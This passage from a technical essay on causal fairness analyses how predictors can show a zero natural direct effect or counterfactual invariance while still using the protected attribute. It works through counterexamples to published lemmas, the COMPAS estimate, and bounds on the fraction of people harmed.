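This offers limited reassurance, because near-cancellation is not exceptional. Suppose R fell by two points instead of one for one applicant in a thousand. The predictor would no longer be invariant, but 99.9% of outputs would not change, and the NDE would still be 1. An auditor who finds that almost no outputs change therefore learns little about the direct effect.

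Developers also produce cancellation on purpose. Kusner and colleagues' insurer did so by subtracting race, and penalising a predictor during training for any response to the attribute also encourages cancellation. Kilbertus and colleagues similarly argue that coincidences causal researchers usually assume away are not pathological and arise naturally when people design predictors.

### Putting R in the independence condition

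The sufficient condition from Quinzan and colleagues excludes this kind of cancellation if R is in W, the set of variables that define the groups being compared. They require Ŷ to be independent of A and W together, given an adjustment set S. The predictor above fails this condition because U + V and R both contain V.

But the condition is too strict for anyone who considers R legitimate, because it lets the output depend on neither A nor R given S. In the hiring example, the predictor would have to ignore the qualification, which would remove the indirect effect as well as the direct one.

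A developer who only wants an NDE of zero can ask for less:

Ŷ independent of A, given R and S

This moves R to the other side of the bar, so the output may vary with R but not with A among people who share the same R and S. It still excludes the cancelling predictor, because among people with R = r, V equals r + A and the prediction is U + r + A, which depends on the group. The developer could penalise violations with the same measure of dependence that Quinzan and colleagues use. The result would be the comparison of predictions described earlier, with S as the baseline covariates, so it also relies on the mediation formula. Quinzan and colleagues left path-specific versions of their method to future work because these are even harder to identify.

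### Does invariance rule out a direct arrow?

If a predictor's only inputs are A and R, its NDE must be zero when the graph has no arrow A → Ŷ. Lemma 3.1 in Fawkes and Evans would let us infer that this arrow is missing. It states that if a variable is invariant for every individual when A changes, the graph has no arrow from A to that variable.

A smaller version of the cancelling predictor is a counterexample. Keep R = −A + V and let Ŷ = A + R. Then Ŷ = V for everyone, so the predictor is invariant. But its equation uses A, so the graph needs an arrow from A to Ŷ. Changing A with R held fixed changes the output by one point, so the NDE is 1.

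The mistake is in one step of the proof. Fawkes and Evans want to show that A makes no difference to the output once we know its other direct causes. In this example, the step would be

E[Ŷ(1) | R = r, A = 1] = E[Ŷ(1) | R = r, A = 0]

Since Ŷ(1) = V, each side is the average of V. But R = r means that V = r + 1 in group 1 and V = r in group 0, so the sides differ by one. People in different groups who have the same R have different background terms, because A affects R. Comparing only people who also have the same V doesn't help, because R and V together determine A, so the other group contains nobody to compare with.

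The lemma does hold for a variable whose other direct causes are all unaffected by A. The theorem about discrete models has a separate proof and still holds.

### Equal averages at each value of R

Plečko and Meinshausen also define a weaker form of resolved fairness for the whole population, which requires Ŷ(1, r) and Ŷ(0, r) to have the same distribution for every fixed r. In Proposition 2 they state that this is sufficient for a zero NDE, and in the proof they replace r with R(0). That step would be valid if Ŷ(1, r) and Ŷ(0, r) were equal for each person, but not when only their distributions are equal, because R(0) varies from person to person and may be related to how the attribute affects them.

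For example, suppose half of all applicants live in cities (C = 1) and half in the country (C = 0). With A = 0, 90% of city applicants would have a qualification, compared with 10% of country applicants. A predictor gives everyone in group 0 a score of zero. In group 1, it gives qualified city applicants one point and takes one point from qualified country applicants:

Ŷ = A × R × (2C − 1)

If everybody had the qualification, moving from group 0 to group 1 would raise half the scores by a point and lower the other half by a point. If nobody had it, no score would change. So the average effect is zero at each fixed value of R. But most of the people who would actually have the qualification live in cities, and

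NDE = 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × (−1) = 0.4

This example matches only the means. To match the full distributions, we can replace A with 2A − 1, which is −1 for group 0 and 1 for group 1. At R = 1, half of each group then scores 1 and half scores −1, but the NDE rises to 0.8, so Proposition 2 is false as stated.

Looking at city and country applicants separately reveals the problem, which is why the sufficient condition above requires averages to match within each level of C. Plečko and Meinshausen's own method meets this condition. It leaves the baseline covariates unchanged and matches the joint distribution of all the adapted features, so the predictions also match within each level of C. Under cross-world independence, their predictor therefore has an NDE of zero.

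They also define an intermediate version, which requires Ŷ(1, r) and Ŷ(0, r) to have the same distribution among people with the same actual attribute and features. The features of someone in group 0 already include R(0), so we can set r to that value and get the nested counterfactual. The direct effect is therefore zero for group 0. If C accounts for all the confounding of the attribute, the effect is also zero for the whole population. This argument does not need cross-world independence.

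### Leaving out the attribute

The most obvious way to remove a direct effect is to delete A from the inputs. This works if the remaining inputs are all resolving variables or baseline covariates, because every path from A to Ŷ then passes through R. In Chikahara and colleagues' example of a physically demanding job, deleting sex is enough because the direct arrow from sex to the decision is the only unfair path.

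Deleting A is not enough to make the natural direct effect zero if the predictor still uses an unresolved feature. In the linear model, deleting A makes w_A zero but leaves w_X·α, which was −6 points for the score that rewarded long unbroken employment.

Kilbertus and colleagues work through a linear model of the same form. Without A as an input, the only general way to make the effect zero is to set w_X to zero as well. But X may also carry some of the resolving variable's influence, along the path A → R → X → Ŷ, and this legitimate influence disappears too. If the predictor can use A, we can instead set

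w_A = −w_X·α

and keep X. So a predictor may need to use the attribute in order to have no direct effect of it.

Plečko and Meinshausen extend the formula to any number of features. For each feature, we multiply the coefficients along each path from A that avoids R, add the products, and multiply the sum by the feature's weight. The total over all features, plus the attribute's own weight, must be zero. Their printed version has a minus sign in front of the attribute's weight. Following it literally in the employment example would take six points away from women and double the NDE to −12.

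A developer who can't use the attribute can still delete every feature on a disallowed path, but this may greatly reduce accuracy. Chikahara and colleagues consider a firm where sex hardly affects how many children applicants have, but the number of children indicates a useful skill. Deleting that feature would discard the information about skill and barely improve fairness. In their experiments, deleting all features on disallowed paths lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 73.0% on a dataset of German loan applicants and from 83.2% to 74.7% on the Adult census data.

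### An effect on the outcome is not an effect on the predictor

All the sufficient conditions concern Ŷ. Knowing the direct effect on the recorded outcome Y does not tell us whether they hold.

Nabi and Shpitser's estimate for COMPAS is an example. They did not have the commercial model, so they approximated it with a model that used prior convictions, age and gender to predict whether a defendant got a high score. They left out race because they knew the company did not use it. They reported an odds ratio of 2.1 for the direct effect of race that bypasses prior convictions, and concluded that the company's model was probably "severely discriminatory".

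In the causal graph, race does not affect age or gender, so every path from race to the approximation runs through prior convictions. Race therefore cannot have a natural direct effect on the approximation, and the odds ratio for that effect must be exactly 1.

Their figure is about something else. They estimated the effect in a joint model of race, convictions, covariates and the score, in which the only constraint was that the chance of a high score given convictions and covariates had to equal the approximation. That chance is an average over racial groups:

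P(Y = 1 | r, c) = Σ_a P(Y = 1 | a, r, c) × P(a | r, c)

The average rate of high scores does not determine the rate in each racial group. Suppose half of the defendants with a certain record, age and gender are African-American, and 40% of all these defendants get high scores. The rate could be 40% in both racial groups, which gives an odds ratio of 1, or it could be 50% and 30%, which gives 2.3. The 2.1 therefore appears to measure how COMPAS's actual scores differed by race among otherwise similar defendants.

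That difference may well matter, because COMPAS also takes account of family history, social status and other parts of a criminal record, and race could affect the score through any of these without changing the number of prior convictions. Hidden common causes could also contribute. But the figure describes the recorded score, so changing the race-blind approximation would not reduce it.

The two effects can differ even when a predictor fits the data perfectly. Suppose Ŷ = E[Y | A, R, C] and nothing unmeasured confounds A and R. The NDE on Ŷ then equals the value the mediation formula gives for Y, even if that value is wrong for Y. For the employer who hired based on unrecorded ability, the formula gave 0.10 although the true effect was zero. A predictor trained on those records would have a real NDE of 0.10, because it would use group membership as a proxy for ability.

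When the same employer also penalised group 1 by 10 percentage points, the formula gave zero. A predictor trained on those decisions would therefore have an NDE of zero even though the employer had discriminated.

### When averaging puts the effect back

The same distinction affects Nabi and Shpitser's repair. Their prediction rule averages over any variable whose model the repair may have altered. With the plug-in estimator, these variables include R but not A.

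Suppose a repair of the original hiring example produced rates of 0.15 without the qualification and 0.55 with it, in both groups. The repaired outcome has no direct effect, since group membership makes no difference once we know the qualification. As before, 80% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 are qualified, so averaging over the qualification gives these predictions:

- group 0: 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.47
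- group 1: 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.35

The predictor now depends on group membership and nothing else. Holding an applicant's qualification fixed has no effect on it, so

NDE on Ŷ, bypassing R = 0.35 − 0.47 = −0.12

This is larger than the NDE of −0.10 in the original hiring decisions. In the repaired distribution, the 12-point gap came entirely from qualifications, which everyone had agreed was fair. Averaging turned it into a penalty for belonging to group 1. This is hard to describe as removing discrimination, since an unqualified applicant from group 0 scores 0.47 and a qualified applicant from group 1 scores 0.35.

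The repaired outcome and a predictor that used the repaired rates of 0.15 and 0.55 directly would both have an NDE of zero and an NIE of −0.12. Predicting from C alone, as the rule requires with inverse-probability weighting or the triply robust estimator, would also give an NDE of zero, because the attribute does not affect C.

The problem probably affects the 2018 experiment on the Adult data. The repair allowed sex to affect income through education and work, but the predictor averaged over both, so any of that influence that remained could reach the prediction only through sex itself. A woman with a doctorate would get the same prediction as a woman of the same age and nationality who left school at 16.

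The COMPAS experiment on reoffending seems to have avoided this problem, since its predictor could use each person's prior convictions. A developer can avoid it by calculating the NDE for the final predictor, after any averaging, instead of relying on the effect in the repaired distribution.

### Opposite effects behind a zero average

A predictor can have an NDE of zero without meeting any of the sufficient conditions. The NDE is an average, so it can be zero because direct effects on different people cancel, as in the repaired distribution, where unqualified members of group 1 lost 6.7 percentage points and qualified members gained 1.7.

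Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, propose measuring how many people a direct effect harms. For a decision where a higher value is better, they define the fraction negatively affected as

P(Y(1, R(0)) < Y(0))

In one of their examples, the population consists of two equally large groups of people:

| | Y(0) | Y(1, R(0)) | Y(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 1 | 0 | 1 |
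| Second half | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The direct effect is −1 for the first half of the population and +1 for the second, so the NDE is zero even though the direct effect harms half the population. The indirect effects are the reverse, so nobody's final outcome changes, and the outcome is counterfactually invariant for every individual. So even a zero NDE and full invariance together do not guarantee that the direct effect is zero for anybody.

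Because no record contains both outcomes for one person, data can usually give only a range for the fraction harmed. Yan and colleagues derive the narrowest possible range from the distributions of the two outcomes. For a yes-or-no decision with an NDE of zero, both outcomes have the same acceptance rate p, and the fraction harmed lies between

0 and min(p, 1 − p)

If an employer hires 52% of applicants, a zero NDE is therefore compatible with anywhere from 0% to 48% of them being harmed. Covariates can narrow this range. If the hiring rate is 90% for older applicants and 14% for younger ones under either value of the attribute, and the age groups are equally large, at most 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 12% of applicants are harmed.

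A favourable average can also hide harm. In a simulation by Yan and colleagues, the NDE was +1.154, but the direct effect harmed 41% of people. With perfect data, their method would have put that share between 22% and 45%. They also analysed Moving to Opportunity, a US experiment that offered housing vouchers to poor families and improved adults' mental health on average. They estimate that the offer harmed the mental health of at least 27% of adults through routes other than neighbourhood poverty. The experimenters randomised the vouchers but not where families lived, so this estimate assumes that neighbourhood poverty and mental health have no hidden common cause.

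Chikahara and colleagues try to prevent individual effects during training. On simulated data, where they knew both potential outcomes, a constraint on the mean brought the average unfair effect close to zero but left many individual effects. Their own penalty uses an upper bound on the probability that the decision about a person would change. If p₀ is the acceptance rate at the baseline and p₁ is the rate with the attribute switched along the unfair paths, the bound is

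2 × [p₁(1 − p₀) + p₀(1 − p₁)]

The factor of 2 makes the bound valid however the two outcomes are related. When the average effect is zero, both rates equal p and the bound becomes 4p(1 − p). This is small only if the predictor accepts almost nobody or almost everybody. For the bound to be below 0.05, p must be below 1.3% or above 98.7%.

The penalty can therefore be large even for a predictor that is perfectly fair to individuals. A predictor that accepts exactly the people with the qualification would not change its decision about anyone if we switched the attribute and held R fixed. But 80% of people would have the qualification at the baseline, so the bound is 4 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.64. On the Adult data, Chikahara and colleagues' classifier was 75.2% accurate, about the same as predicting a low income for everyone, which suggests that the penalty had pushed it towards making the same prediction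 for nearly everyone.

An auditor does not need such a bound for a known predictor whose only inputs are A, R and C. The auditor can enter each combination of R and C with both A = 0 and A = 1 and check that the output is the same. If the outputs match, the predictor is invariant to A with R held fixed, so there are no opposite effects to cancel. If the predictor also uses unresolved features, the auditor would need to know how each person's features would have responded to the change in A, and must again use ranges or assumptions about individuals.
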